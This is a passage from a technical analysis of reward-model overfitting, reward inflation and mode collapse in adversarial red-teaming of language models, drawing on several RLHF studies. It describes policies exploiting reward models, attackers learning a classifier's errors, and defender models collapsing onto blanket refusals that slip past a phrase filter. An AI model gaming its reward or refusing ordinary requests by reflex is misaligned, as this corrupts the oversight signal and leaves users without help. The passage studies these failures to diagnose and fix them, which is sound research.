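| Harmless replies score above zero | Attack success rate too high | Held-out classifier or human labels |
| Harmful replies score below zero | Attack success rate too low | The same, applied to replies that passed |
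| The policy overoptimises the score | Proxy reward keeps improving | Gold reward plotted against KL |
| The attacker repeats itself | Possibly none | Diversity within each model |
| The defender handles only recent attackers | Low attack success rate against the latest attacker | Every attacker against every defender |

Researchers can also compare whole distributions of rewards using a distance called maximum mean discrepancy, or look inside the reward model for signs that a reply exploits it.

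A held-out classifier is one that was not used in training. Ma and colleagues used Perspective API this way, and it did not flag the Trump headlines that their toxicity model scored at 15. They put the same request to Llama-2-7b-chat and OpenChat-3.5. The toxicity model scored the replies at 7 and 12, and Perspective API flagged neither. Testing the attack on more defenders with the toxicity model alone would therefore have made it look more effective, because that model gave all of them high scores.

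A disagreement doesn't show which judge is wrong. A detector of abusive text could easily miss polite instructions for a crime. People need to label a sample of replies from both sides of the threshold. Suppose a toxicity model flags 100 of 1,000 replies, and people find that 60% of the flagged replies and 5% of the others are harmful. That makes 60 plus 45, or 105, harmful replies. The measured rate of 10% is then close to the true rate of 10.5%, even though 40 of the 100 apparent successes are false. A red team model trained on these scores would learn from all 40 false ones.

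The judge also needs to be independent of the reward models, including in the data it learned from. Dai and colleagues evaluated their language models with a separate cost model that they never used for training, but it had learned from preference data from the same three rounds, so it could share errors with the cost models that supplied the rewards. Their human labels are better evidence. By those labels, the share of harmful replies on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. They also had people and GPT-4 compare replies from the first and last models. The resulting ratings imply that the last model would win about 80% of comparisons on harmlessness when people judge and 82% when GPT-4 does. On helpfulness, the figures were 89% and 80%. An automated judge can thus agree closely with people on one quality and less closely on another.

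A single evaluation at the end of training can't show when the damage began. For that, researchers can plot gold reward against the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward in their PPO runs followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and is back at its starting value by about 148. The second figure is always about 7.4 times the first under this formula.

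Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different training algorithms, because a policy can drift in ways that don't affect the reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. In adversarial training, the blue team model's divergence also depends on the prompts, which change whenever the attacker does. Measuring it on a fixed set of prompts would keep the iterations comparable, but could miss drift that appears only under new attacks. The gold model also has to be free of the proxy's faults, or both reward curves will rise together.

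The attacker-by-defender table tests whether progress depends on a particular opponent. Ma and colleagues paired attackers and defenders from different iterations and recorded the attack success rate for each pairing. The rate for the final pair was about 10%, which on its own could mean either that a strong defender was holding off a strong attacker or that both were weak. The other pairings suggest that both sides improved, as measured by the toxicity model. Training the attacker raised its success rate against the untrained defender from 40% to 70%, and training the defender lowered the untrained attacker's rate from 40% to nearly zero.

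A full table can also reveal forgetting, in which a defender resists the latest attacker but has become vulnerable to an earlier one. Tests against a single opponent do not reliably detect forgetting. A defender trained against one fixed attacker averaged a toxicity of −9.65 against that attacker but +7.43 against an attacker from GRTS.

Estimates of uncertainty should treat each three-round dialogue as one observation, because its rounds are not independent. Ma and colleagues found that a high attack success rate in one round tended to rise in the next, and a low one tended to fall, because each reply depends on the conversation so far.

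After 15 iterations, each population contains 16 models, which makes 256 pairings. The same toxicity model scored all of them, so its errors can affect the whole table. A held-out classifier could score the saved dialogues to produce a second table without further training. If later attackers improved only in the first table, they had probably learned to exploit the toxicity model. There would be a much stronger case that they had found real weaknesses if they improved in both tables and their output stayed varied.

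## The view that inflated rewards make training unstable

The overfitted toxicity model in Ma and colleagues' comparison gave scores on a much larger scale than the other model. On one view, training became unstable because these scores were too large for the rest of the set-up, and a model that ranked every reply correctly would have caused the same instability if its scores had been as large. This view is right only if overfitting inflates scores and PPO handles inflated scores badly.

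### Why the gaps between scores keep growing

Take one training comparison, and let $d$ be the preferred reply's score minus the other reply's score. The Bradley–Terry loss for the pair, and its slope, are

$$\ell(d)=\log(1+e^{-d}), \qquad \ell'(d)=-\frac{1}{1+e^{d}}$$

The slope is about −0.12 at a gap of 2 and −0.007 at a gap of 5. It approaches zero but never reaches it, so every further training step widens the gap a little.

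Disagreement between labels normally limits the gap between two replies' scores. Suppose the data contain many judgements of the same two replies, and 73% of them favour one reply. The average loss is then lowest at a gap of about 1, because a wider gap would raise the loss on the other 27% of judgements by more than it lowered the loss on the majority. However, most pairs in a preference dataset appear only once, with a single label. Disagreement still limits the gaps if the reward model has learned general features, since similar pairs often have opposite labels. A model that memorises can distinguish the similar pairs and fit each label separately. Once it ranks every training pair correctly, multiplying all its scores by any number above 1 lowers the loss on every pair.

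The Safe-RLHF cost model's loss has two extra terms, for safe and harmful labels. These terms are also logistic, so scaling up the scores lowers them too if the model fits all the labels. The easiest way to do this is to increase the final layer's weights, which also inflates scores for unfamiliar dialogues.

In the simplest case, where gradient descent adjusts a single reward gap directly, the gap grows slowly, widening by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in training time. How inflated an overfitted model's rewards become therefore depends on how long it trains, which Ma and colleagues don't report for the smaller dataset.

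### Replies that people rarely compared

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) traces both overfitting and overoptimisation to this property of the loss. Its example has three replies, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The data compare A with B 1,000 times and A with C once. The 1,000 comparisons fix the gap between A and B near its true value. In the single comparison with C, A has a 73% chance of winning. Whichever reply wins, the loss is lowest when the gap between A and C is infinite.

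If the reward model scores A highest, its ranking is right and only the size of the gap is wrong. If it scores C highest, a worthless reply leads by an unlimited margin, and a policy with a weak KL penalty will converge on it. So the example only partly supports the view about scale. Inflation makes the mistake about C much more harmful, but the policy loses true reward only when the ranking is wrong.

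The same example shows why reward models do better with little training. After one gradient step from equal scores, each reply's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. For A, this difference is about 731 − 269 = 462. For C, it is either 1 or −1, so A still ranks first even if it lost to C.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to soften the labels during training. After each pass over the data, the training program replaces every label with a weighted average of the old label and the reward model's prediction. The prediction had a weight of 0.7 in their language-model experiments. If the label is 1 and the model gives the preferred reply a 60% chance, the new label is 0.72. The reward gap that best fits the label is then 0.94 instead of infinity. With suitable step sizes, the model learns frequently compared pairs before their labels soften much, while the labels of rare pairs drift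 towards 0.5, which means no preference.

They tested this on reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, using comparisons labelled by a 6-billion-parameter gold model. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes through the data. With softened labels, the loss on held-out comparisons kept falling. They then trained a 125-million-parameter policy on the best checkpoint from each method. The gold reward started to fall after a few thousand PPO steps with the ordinary reward model, but kept rising with the one trained on softened labels.

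On a second dataset, of text summaries, overfitting hardly affected the reward models' accuracy, yet the policies still got clearly different gold rewards. This would make sense if the size of the gaps between scores mattered as well as which reply scored higher. But the reward models' losses also differed little, and badly inflated gaps would normally raise the loss on held-out pairs. Zhu and colleagues don't report how large the scores were. Softening the labels can also change which reply the model ranks first, so the improvement might come from fewer ranking errors, smaller gaps or both.

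Someone still has to decide when to stop the remedy, because Zhu and colleagues prove that if it runs until it converges, every reply gets the same score.

### Larger scores weaken the KL penalty

As the exact solution showed, doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. The same trade-off holds for any factor $c$:

$$c\,\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}} \;=\; c\left(\mathbb{E}[r]-\frac{\beta}{c}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right)$$

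The factor outside the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best, so the optimum is the one for a KL weight of $\beta/c$.

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and a prompt has three possible replies, with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The optimal policy multiplies the starting probabilities by $e^0$, $e^1$ and $e^2$, which gives 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48, and divides each result by their total of 2.79. The last column shows the same calculation with rewards of 0, 5 and 10.

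| Reward | Starting probability | Optimum | Optimum with rewards five times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.99 |

The reward model ranks the replies identically in both cases. If the three replies have nothing in common, the policy's Vendi score falls from about 2.7 to 1.06, so inflation alone can cause mode collapse. The KL penalty is meant to preserve variety, but inflated scores weaken its effect even when $\beta$ stays the same.

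Ma and colleagues' $\beta$ of 0.04 was already small, but weakening it further can still matter. Any particular long reply starts out extremely improbable, so complete collapse onto it incurs a large KL penalty even at this $\beta$. Suppose the starting model would write a certain 50-token reply with an average probability of 0.1 per token. A policy that always gave this reply would have a KL divergence of about 115, and its penalty would be 4.6 points. If the reply scores 3 points above the average, the penalty exceeds the gain, and the policy's net score is lower than at the start. With scores five times larger, the gain is 15 points, which exceeds the penalty, so collapse raises the net score.

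### What PPO does with large scores

Instability is a property of the path that training takes to the optimum, and the optimum doesn't depend on that path. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward a reply will earn from each point onwards. The advantage, which is the reward minus this prediction, measures whether a reply did better than expected.

Many implementations normalise the advantages, which removes part of the problem. *REINFORCE++* (2025) describes a critic-free method that subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, then subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation. Without a KL penalty, multiplying every reward by $c$ would have no effect, because it would scale the numerator and denominator equally, but with a penalty it still changes the ratio of reward to penalty.

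Suppose a batch has two replies. One has a reward of 3 and a penalty of 4, for a total of −1, and the other has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1, for a total of 0. After normalisation, their advantages are −1 and +1. If the rewards are five times larger and the penalties stay the same, the totals are 11 and 4, and the advantages are +1 and −1. The update is the same size but in the opposite direction.

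Normalising the advantages doesn't protect the critic from inflated rewards. The critic usually learns by reducing its squared error, and the squared error for the same relative mistake grows with the square of the reward scale. If the critic predicts 8 and the reply earns 10, the squared error is 4. If scores are five times larger, it predicts 40 against 50, and the squared error is 100. Errors this big can cause large, erratic changes to the critic's weights. Optimisers such as Adam partly compensate by adjusting their steps to the recent size of the gradients, but the critic's predictions then have to change much more at about the same speed. While those predictions are wrong, the advantages are wrong too. If the critic predicts too low a score for one kind of dialogue, poor replies in that dialogue look better than expected and become more likely.

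*OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes a widely available training framework, lists several measures for stabilising training, including normalising the rewards, normalising the advantages and starting the critic from the reward model's weights. Ma and colleagues' published settings include only the last of these. Their critics started from the toxicity model, so the predictions were at least on the right scale, but the blue team model's reward is the negative of toxicity. Unless the code reversed the sign, the blue team's critic would have started by predicting +5 where the right answer was −5, and a larger reward scale would have made that initial error larger.

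### How an attacker and a defender can overshoot

When two models train against each other, each one's mistakes change the other's task. A toy game shows how reward scale could turn back-and-forth changes into growing swings. Let $x$ measure how strongly the red team favours one kind of attack over another, and let $y$ measure how much more exposed the blue team is to the first kind than to the second. Negative values mean the reverse. The average toxicity is $c\,x\,y$. In each round, the red team changes $x$ by $ky$, then the blue team changes $y$ by $-kx$, where $k$ is the step size multiplied by $c$. At $x=y=0$, both changes are zero.

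| Round | $x$ and $y$ when $k=0.5$ | $x$ and $y$ when $k=2.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1, −0.5 | 1, −2.5 |
| 2 | 0.75, −0.88 | −5.3, 10.6 |
| 3 | 0.31, −1.03 | 21.3, −42.7 |
| 4 | −0.20, −0.93 | −85.3, 170.7 |

With the smaller $k$, the two sides circle the equilibrium at roughly their starting distance. When the scores are five times larger, the blue team overcorrects, the red team switches to the opposite attack and overshoots too, and both values soon grow about fourfold each round. The swings stay bounded when $k$ is below 2 and grow without limit when it is above 2.

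Probabilities are bounded, so a real policy would swing between extremes instead of growing forever. Normalising the advantages would also stop $c$ from affecting the step size. The toy game doesn't describe GRTS closely, because GRTS trains each new model at length against a frozen population. The argument is stronger for systems in which two models take short turns updating on raw rewards.

### Tests of smaller and bounded scores

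Reward scale is easy to correct by dividing the scores by their standard deviation, so if training still fails after that, critics of this view can argue that scale was not the real problem. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested this correction and several others in ordinary RLHF. They trained a reward model on about 33,000 comparisons, reaching about 70% accuracy, then used PPO with a KL weight of 0.005 to train Gemma2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 compared the trained model's replies with those of the starting model. A win rate of 50% would mean no change, and the rates below are adjusted for length.

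| Treatment of the scores | Win rate after one epoch |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10% |
| Subtract the running mean and divide by the running standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.00% |
| Penalise large scores while training the reward model | 0.00% |
| Log-sigmoid of the lead over a strong reference score | 47.56% |
| Rescale so that the running minimum is 0 and the maximum is 1 | 66.98% |
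| Sigmoid of the lead over reference replies | 70.81% |

Standardising the scores didn't help at all, and replies grew to about three and a half times the length of the starting model's. This would be strong evidence against the view that scale does the damage if min–max rescaling hadn't succeeded. At any given moment, both methods subtract one number and divide by another, so neither changes the ranking of replies or the relative size of the gaps, but their divisors differ. If the scores' running range covers ten standard deviations, min–max scores are ten times smaller than standardised ones, which is equivalent to raising the KL weight from 0.005 to 0.05. Standardising may have failed because the scores were still too large for such a weak KL penalty.

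The standard deviation may also have contributed because, unlike the running range, which can only grow, it can shrink if the policy's output narrows. Dividing by a smaller number would then magnify the remaining reward differences between replies when the policy was already collapsing.

Fu and colleagues also changed the KL weight directly. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate, as the equivalence between scale and $\beta$ would suggest. Capping scores at a fixed value, such as 5, had a similar effect. The clip that failed instead had an upper limit that followed the running mean, so the limit could rise along with the policy's scores.

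The penalty on large scores is particularly relevant because Fu and colleagues credit it to *Safe RLHF*, the source of the code Ma and colleagues used. Ma and colleagues don't list a coefficient for it. The penalty failed in Fu and colleagues' test at a coefficient of 0.005, but they don't report how much it shrank the scores.

The best result came from the paper's own method, Preference as Reward, which subtracts a reference reply's score from the policy's score and applies the sigmoid (logistic) function. A lead of 1 point gives a reward of 0.73, a lead of 3 gives 0.95, and a lead of 10 gives almost exactly 1. This keeps extreme scores from dominating the critic's errors, but it doesn't undo overconfidence. If overfitting has tripled the scores, a 1-point lead becomes a 3-point lead, and the reward rises from 0.73 to 0.95. The method also preserves the order of the replies, so if a toxicity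 model scored a harmless reply far above the reference, the attacker would still receive nearly the maximum reward.

Fu and colleagues then compared this method with unmodified scores on four models. With unmodified scores, Gemma2-9B at first showed the usual pattern of overoptimisation, but after about 2,600 steps the proxy reward collapsed and the win rate dropped to zero. Llama3.1-8B failed similarly. Exploiting a reward model raises the proxy reward, so this collapse means that PPO itself had broken down. With sigmoid rewards, Gemma2-9B trained stably and Llama3.1-8B kept a win rate above 60%. Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually with either kind of reward, so large scores don't destabilise every model.

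Fu and colleagues attribute the instability to the critic, and their curves show a steadier critic loss with bounded rewards. They found a smaller benefit with GRPO, an algorithm that has no critic. That fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. GRPO normally divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of replies to the same prompt, which also removes differences of scale and could itself explain the smaller benefit. They say bounded rewards did little for the best checkpoint's win rate. The main benefit was a longer period in which training could be stopped safely.

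### Scores can also vary too little

Shrinking the scores too far slows training. If a policy's likely replies to a prompt all have nearly the same score, training has little to distinguish them by. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the variance, at the start of training, of the reward model's scores for the policy's own replies to a prompt, averaged over prompts. Multiplying rewards by $c$ multiplies variance by $c^2$, so dividing every score by 10 cuts the variance by a factor of 100 and, other things being equal, raises this lower bound on training time by a factor of about 4.6.

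Their experiments show that even a reward model with no ranking errors can train a policy slowly if its scores are close together. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several reward models. One ranked every pair of replies as the gold model did, but its scores had a variance of only 0.11. The others had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 but ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own replies correctly. Over the first few epochs, the perfectly accurate model raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate ones. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and sometimes fell.

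Razin and colleagues put all the reward models on a common scale before comparing them, so these differences in variance reflect how far apart each model placed the replies that the policy was likely to write, not just differences in units. In adversarial training, a rescaled toxicity model can still give scores with too little variance. If the blue team model gives the same refusal to every attack and every exchange scores −8, the red team model's toxicity scores have zero variance however they are rescaled.

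High variance does not guarantee quality either. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, again with rewards on a common scale. RM-Gemma-2B, the weakest of the four on a standard benchmark, gave the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward. Because RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate, the gold reward did not rise correspondingly.

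### Separating scale from error

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that reward models overfit to features unrelated to real preferences, and that policies then exploit those features. On their account, dividing every score by five would not correct this error.

Fu and colleagues' comparison of standardising and min–max rescaling comes closest to separating the two explanations. Both runs used the same reward model, with the same errors, and differed mainly in how much they shrank the scores. The win rates were 0.03% and 66.98% respectively, so scale can determine whether a reward model's errors ruin a policy. The errors still matter, because if the highest-scoring replies had been the best ones, optimising harder for them could have made the output repetitive but shouldn't have made the win rate collapse.

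Razin and colleagues instead held scale constant while accuracy and variance differed. They found that error still limited the true gain. Neither experiment trained an attacker against a defender, deliberately overfitted a reward model, or measured mode collapse.

For adversarial training, one possible control is to shrink the overfitted toxicity model's scores. Researchers could also multiply the scores of the model trained on more data by five, which would increase their scale without adding ranking errors. In a further run, they could multiply the weights of the KL penalty and the diversity bonus by five as well. The best policy would then be the same as in the original training, so if the swings remained, the likely cause would be the critic or the size of PPO's updates.

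## The view that narrow reward models cause mode collapse

Another explanation of the repetition that Ma and colleagues saw is that a policy's output collapses towards whatever the reward model scores highest. On this view, the collapse is severe if one kind of reply earns the top score for every prompt, and the size of the scores affects only how quickly and how completely it happens. Dividing every score by the same number can slow the collapse, but it doesn't change which reply scores highest.

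An anecdote from Paul Christiano, reported in 2022, is a simple example of the pattern. While he was at OpenAI, researchers there trained a GPT model to write text that a sentiment model scored as positive, and they accidentally took the training too far. The model ended up describing a wedding party whatever story it was given to continue. The plot usually led to the wedding plausibly, but at least once the model broke off the story and began an unrelated one about a wedding. The team had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset, so the behavior may not have extended to other kinds of text.

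One explanation offered in the discussion that followed is that the sentiment model was a weak predictor, probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding scored highest however the story began. Models trained to carry out requests also repeat themselves, but differently for different prompts, because their reward depends on how well they answer the request.

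### How one kind of reply wins for every prompt

A reward can be split into two parts:

$$r(x,y) = g(y) + h(x,y)$$

Here $g$ depends only on the reply, and $h$ depends on how well the reply suits the prompt. A sentiment model's score comes almost entirely from $g$. Suppose another reward model gives up to 3 points for suiting the prompt and 5 for mentioning a wedding. If the prompt asks for a ghost story, a perfect one with no wedding scores 3, a wedding scene that ignores the prompt scores 5, and a good ghost story that ends in a wedding scores close to 8. The policy therefore learns to keep the ghost story and add the wedding, much as the OpenAI model usually did.

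The exact solution given earlier implies that a feature worth $b$ points multiplies the odds of replies that contain it by $e^{b/\beta}$, whatever the prompt. With $b = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. Wedding endings would then go from 1 in 10,000 ghost stories to 69% of them, and from 1 in 100 romances to almost all of them.

A small training set makes such features more likely. Suppose 1,000 features each appear in five training texts, and each has a true 70% chance of coming with a positive label. By chance, about 168 of them will appear only in positive texts. The classifier can't distinguish these from features that are always positive, so it can give them very high scores. With ten times as much data, each feature appears in 50 texts, and the chance that all 50 are positive is about one in 56 million. Real reward models learn overlapping features instead of counting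 separate ones, but they have the same difficulty with rare features.

Training a policy then favours the overrated features, because it searches for the highest scores. Gao and colleagues work out the simplest case, in which the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, the share of any gain in proxy reward that is real equals

$$\frac{\text{variance of gold reward}}{\text{variance of gold reward} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

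If the two variances are equal, half of each extra point is real. Noise of this kind slows improvement but never reverses it, so it can't explain why gold reward eventually falls. Gao and colleagues expect most of the fall to come from features, such as length, that stop tracking quality outside the training data. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and a policy can add length to its answer for almost any prompt. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

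A reward can favour a surface feature without anyone intending it, as a recent commercial case shows. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Much of the later growth came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creatures higher.

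OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. As with the wedding parties, a rewarded feature spread to prompts where it had no purpose. But this was a verbal habit, and the rest of each answer could still vary. OpenAI also doesn't say how it built the reward or how much data went into it, so the case is evidence about surface features, not overfitting.

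### Refusals and the filter that failed to stop them

The blue team model's refusals, which began "As an AI Language Model" in Ma and colleagues' experiments, follow a similar pattern. A refusal is safe for any prompt, while an answer to a dangerous question is safe only if written carefully. Although the toxicity model takes both the prompt and the reply as input, one kind of reply can still score well for every prompt.

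Ma and colleagues filtered out refusals with a stop-word list that covered particular phrases, but the reward favored refusals in any wording. Suppose 10% of replies are refusals before training and the list catches 95% of them. The refusals it misses are then only 0.5% of all replies. If they score 1 point higher than ordinary answers and $\beta$ is 0.1, the exact solution raises them to over 99% of the replies that pass the filter. A stop-word list would have to catch almost every possible refusal to prevent this.

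The filter's effect also depends on what happened to the replies it caught, which Ma and colleagues don't specify. A low reward would have made those wordings rarer, while dropping the replies would not have directly discouraged them.

Even a filter that removes standard refusal wording can make the defender look more varied than it is. A model that words its refusals 50 ways has higher n-gram diversity than a model that words them one way, though both refuse.

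Ma and colleagues conclude from this experiment that learned reward models, though imperfect, are harder to exploit than hand-written rules. The filter's failure shows how easily a policy can get around a list of phrases, but the experiment is weak evidence for their conclusion because the list was meant to correct a learned reward that the policy was already exploiting.

They also say that refusal works so well as a strategy that varied defence is hard to encourage. A bonus for varied wording would have the same weakness as the filter. The defender could earn it by refusing in new ways, unless the reward also measured whether the reply was useful.

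### Errors and narrow standards

The refusal pattern can arise even if the toxicity model makes no mistakes. Refusing a dangerous request is safe, and refusing a harmless one does no harm by the model's standard, but safety is only part of what people want from a reply. A classifier is narrow if it applies its standard correctly but that standard leaves out most of what matters, and it is in error if it misapplies the standard, for example by scoring a harmless reply as harmful.

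The toxicity model's scores of 7 to 15 for the headlines about Donald Trump described earlier, which Perspective API did not flag, look more like an error. The score of 7 was for Llama-2-7b-chat, whose average in Ma and colleagues' other tests was between about −12 and −15. Asking for headlines therefore earned about 20 points more than a typical attack on that defender. The three defenders wrote quite different headlines, but the request and the political subject were the same, which suggests that the toxicity model had tied high scores to the topic. Training on such scores would encourage an attacker to ask for little besides political headlines.

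Ma and colleagues, who attribute the disagreement to differing standards of harm, argue that even a reward model that fitted its preference data perfectly would reproduce the standard of the people who labelled the data. They add that a person's preferences can be inconsistent, in which case no single scale of scores fits them. Three examples can't settle which explanation is right. A better test would be to have people apply the Safe-RLHF labelling rules to a larger set of headlines. If they found nothing harmful, the toxicity model would be wrong by its own standard.

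The distinction matters because the two faults need different remedies:

| Highest-scoring text | Is the score right by the classifier's own standard? | Would more data of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding parties | Partly: weddings are happy, but probably overrated | Probably |
| Refusals | Yes | No |
| Political headlines | Probably not | Probably, if the data include harmless political news |

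More comparisons reduce errors that come from small samples, but they don't add information about a quality that the annotators never judged. Gao and colleagues note a similar limit in their own experiments, which measure the mismatch between a reward model and its labels but not between the labels and what people want.

One way to separate the two causes would be to train several toxicity models on different random sets of 30,000 entries and run the same adversarial training with each. Errors due to chance would differ between toxicity models, so the policies should collapse onto different replies, whereas a narrow standard would lead most of them to the same reply, such as a refusal. Ma and colleagues compared only one small training set with one large one, so their result can't distinguish between the two causes.

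### Attackers judged by a different classifier

A held-out classifier can help show whether an attacker has found real weaknesses in the defender or only errors in the classifier it trained against, because both classifiers should usually classify attacks that exploit real weaknesses as successes.

*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) describes a case in which a hate-speech classifier rewarded failed attacks. The classifier, based on the older language model RoBERTa, supplied the rewards for training a small GPT-2 attacker against Llama-2-7b-chat. In the four examples the paper prints, the attacker made a violent or hateful request and Llama-2 plainly refused. The hate-speech classifier scored these exchanges between 0.72 and 0.96, while Llama-Guard, a second classifier that judged them afterward, scored them between 0.00 and 0.02. Llama-2's refusals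 mentioned the requested harm, such as poisoning or torture, and the hate-speech classifier may have been responding to those words.

Changing the training algorithm didn't fix this. The first attacker was a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. Attackers trained with REINFORCE, or with PPO and a bonus for novelty, had the same fault. Using Llama-Guard as the reward model did help, although Llama-Guard then supplied both the rewards and the evaluation.

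These scores also show how the choice of classifier could decide which behaviour a defender collapses into, even when it faces the same attacks. Ma and colleagues' toxicity model rewarded the blue team model for refusing. The hate-speech classifier would have penalised the four refusals above, so a defender trained on it would learn to avoid them or to reword them without naming the harm.

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) offers evidence against this view. Its attackers also trained with a RoBERTa toxicity classifier as a reward model. That classifier's scores for the replies the attackers elicited correlated strongly with other classifiers' scores, and the paper concludes that the attackers had not overfitted to a single classifier.

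However, a strong correlation can hide many false successes. Suppose two classifiers agree that 450 replies are toxic and 450 are harmless, but the first also flags 100 that the second considers harmless. Their verdicts still have a correlation of 0.82, yet the second classifier rejects 18% of the first's apparent successes. Both papers may be right. If a defender usually complies, toxic requests produce toxic replies that most classifiers recognise. The hate-speech classifier's fault matters when the defender is safety-trained and its refusals mention the harm.

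More recently, *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reported that attackers trained with a modified GFlowNet method produced attacks that also generalised well to other toxicity classifiers and defenders. That makes it less likely that the attackers had mainly learned one classifier's errors.

Kwon and colleagues also describe how errors can narrow an attacker's search. A toxicity classifier may give gibberish an essentially random score, such as 0.2 or 0.3. If the defender refuses most readable attacks, those attacks score close to zero, so gibberish scores higher. The attacker can then settle on gibberish before it finds a readable attack that would score much higher still.

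Their remedy gives an attack no reward if its least likely tokens are too improbable under a reference model. Ma and colleagues' list of refusal phrases missed many refusals, but this filter uses a property that most gibberish shares. Together with two changes to the training loss, it produced 134 unique attacks at a success rate of 92%, compared with 17 unique attacks for an earlier GFlowNet method. Fluent errors such as the Trump headlines would still pass the filter.

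Success under a second judge doesn't show that an attacker's attacks are varied. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes attackers trained from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, with rewards from a language model judge. They also beat the untrained Qwen3-8B on new kinds of goals when detectors from garak, a tool for testing language models, judged the attacks. Yet the untrained model's successful attacks were on average slightly more diverse than those of the best trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, the more successful ones were also more diverse, so success and variety don't always trade off.

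### More comparisons and larger reward models

If errors from small samples cause much of the damage, a better reward model should delay it. Gao and colleagues tested this in 2022 with GPT-3-style models. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 comparisons and used each to train a policy with 1.2 billion parameters.

Larger reward models gave higher gold reward and postponed its fall. In the formula $R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$ introduced earlier, $a$ stayed about the same in the PPO runs as the reward model grew, while $b$ fell smoothly. A small decrease in $b$ lets a policy train much further before its gold reward starts to fall. For illustration, with $a = 1$, lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak gold reward from a KL divergence of about 20 to about 106 and raises it by about 70%.

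More comparisons also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

Both of Ma and colleagues' training sets had far more than 2,000 entries, so the smaller one was not obviously too small to learn from. But Gao and colleagues' labels came from a gold model that always picked the reply it scored higher. Human labelers sometimes disagree, so a reward model probably needs more human labels to learn the same amount.

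Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. If that is true of toxicity models, this loss would help predict how badly adversarial training will go, so its absence from Ma and colleagues' comparison matters more.

Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not overoptimize the reward model sooner, though two sizes are not enough to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also took their prompts from a fixed distribution, and a reward model may fail earlier when a red team model chooses the prompts.

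These results measure quality, not diversity. Like the other averages discussed earlier, gold reward scores each reply separately, so it can't show whether replies repeat each other. A policy can therefore become repetitive before its gold reward falls, or even if the reward never falls.

A better reward model may even allow more repetition. A model that always gives one particular reply has a KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$ from the starting model, where $p$ is the starting model's probability of giving that reply. A KL divergence of 20 is enough for a model to always give a reply that the starting model would write about once in 485 million attempts. A divergence of 106 is nearly enough for it to always give the 50-token reply in the previous section, which requires about 115. If researchers stop each run when gold reward peaks, training with the better reward model will produce better replies,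 but possibly fewer kinds.

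## The view that optimisation narrows output even when the reward model is sound

Mode collapse may occur even without an overfitted reward model. On this view, policy training itself narrows the output, because it magnifies slight differences in score and does not reward the policy for keeping several good replies in use. A better toxicity model would then change which replies remain, but the output would still become repetitive.

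### The odds between two replies

In the exact solution given earlier, the factor $Z$ is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels when one reply's probability is divided by another's:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

The final odds are the starting odds times a factor that depends only on the reward gap and $\beta$. With Ma and colleagues' $\beta$ of 0.04, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, and a gap of 0.5 multiplies them by about 270,000. Both gaps are small for a toxicity model whose average scores in their matches ranged from about −10 to 10.

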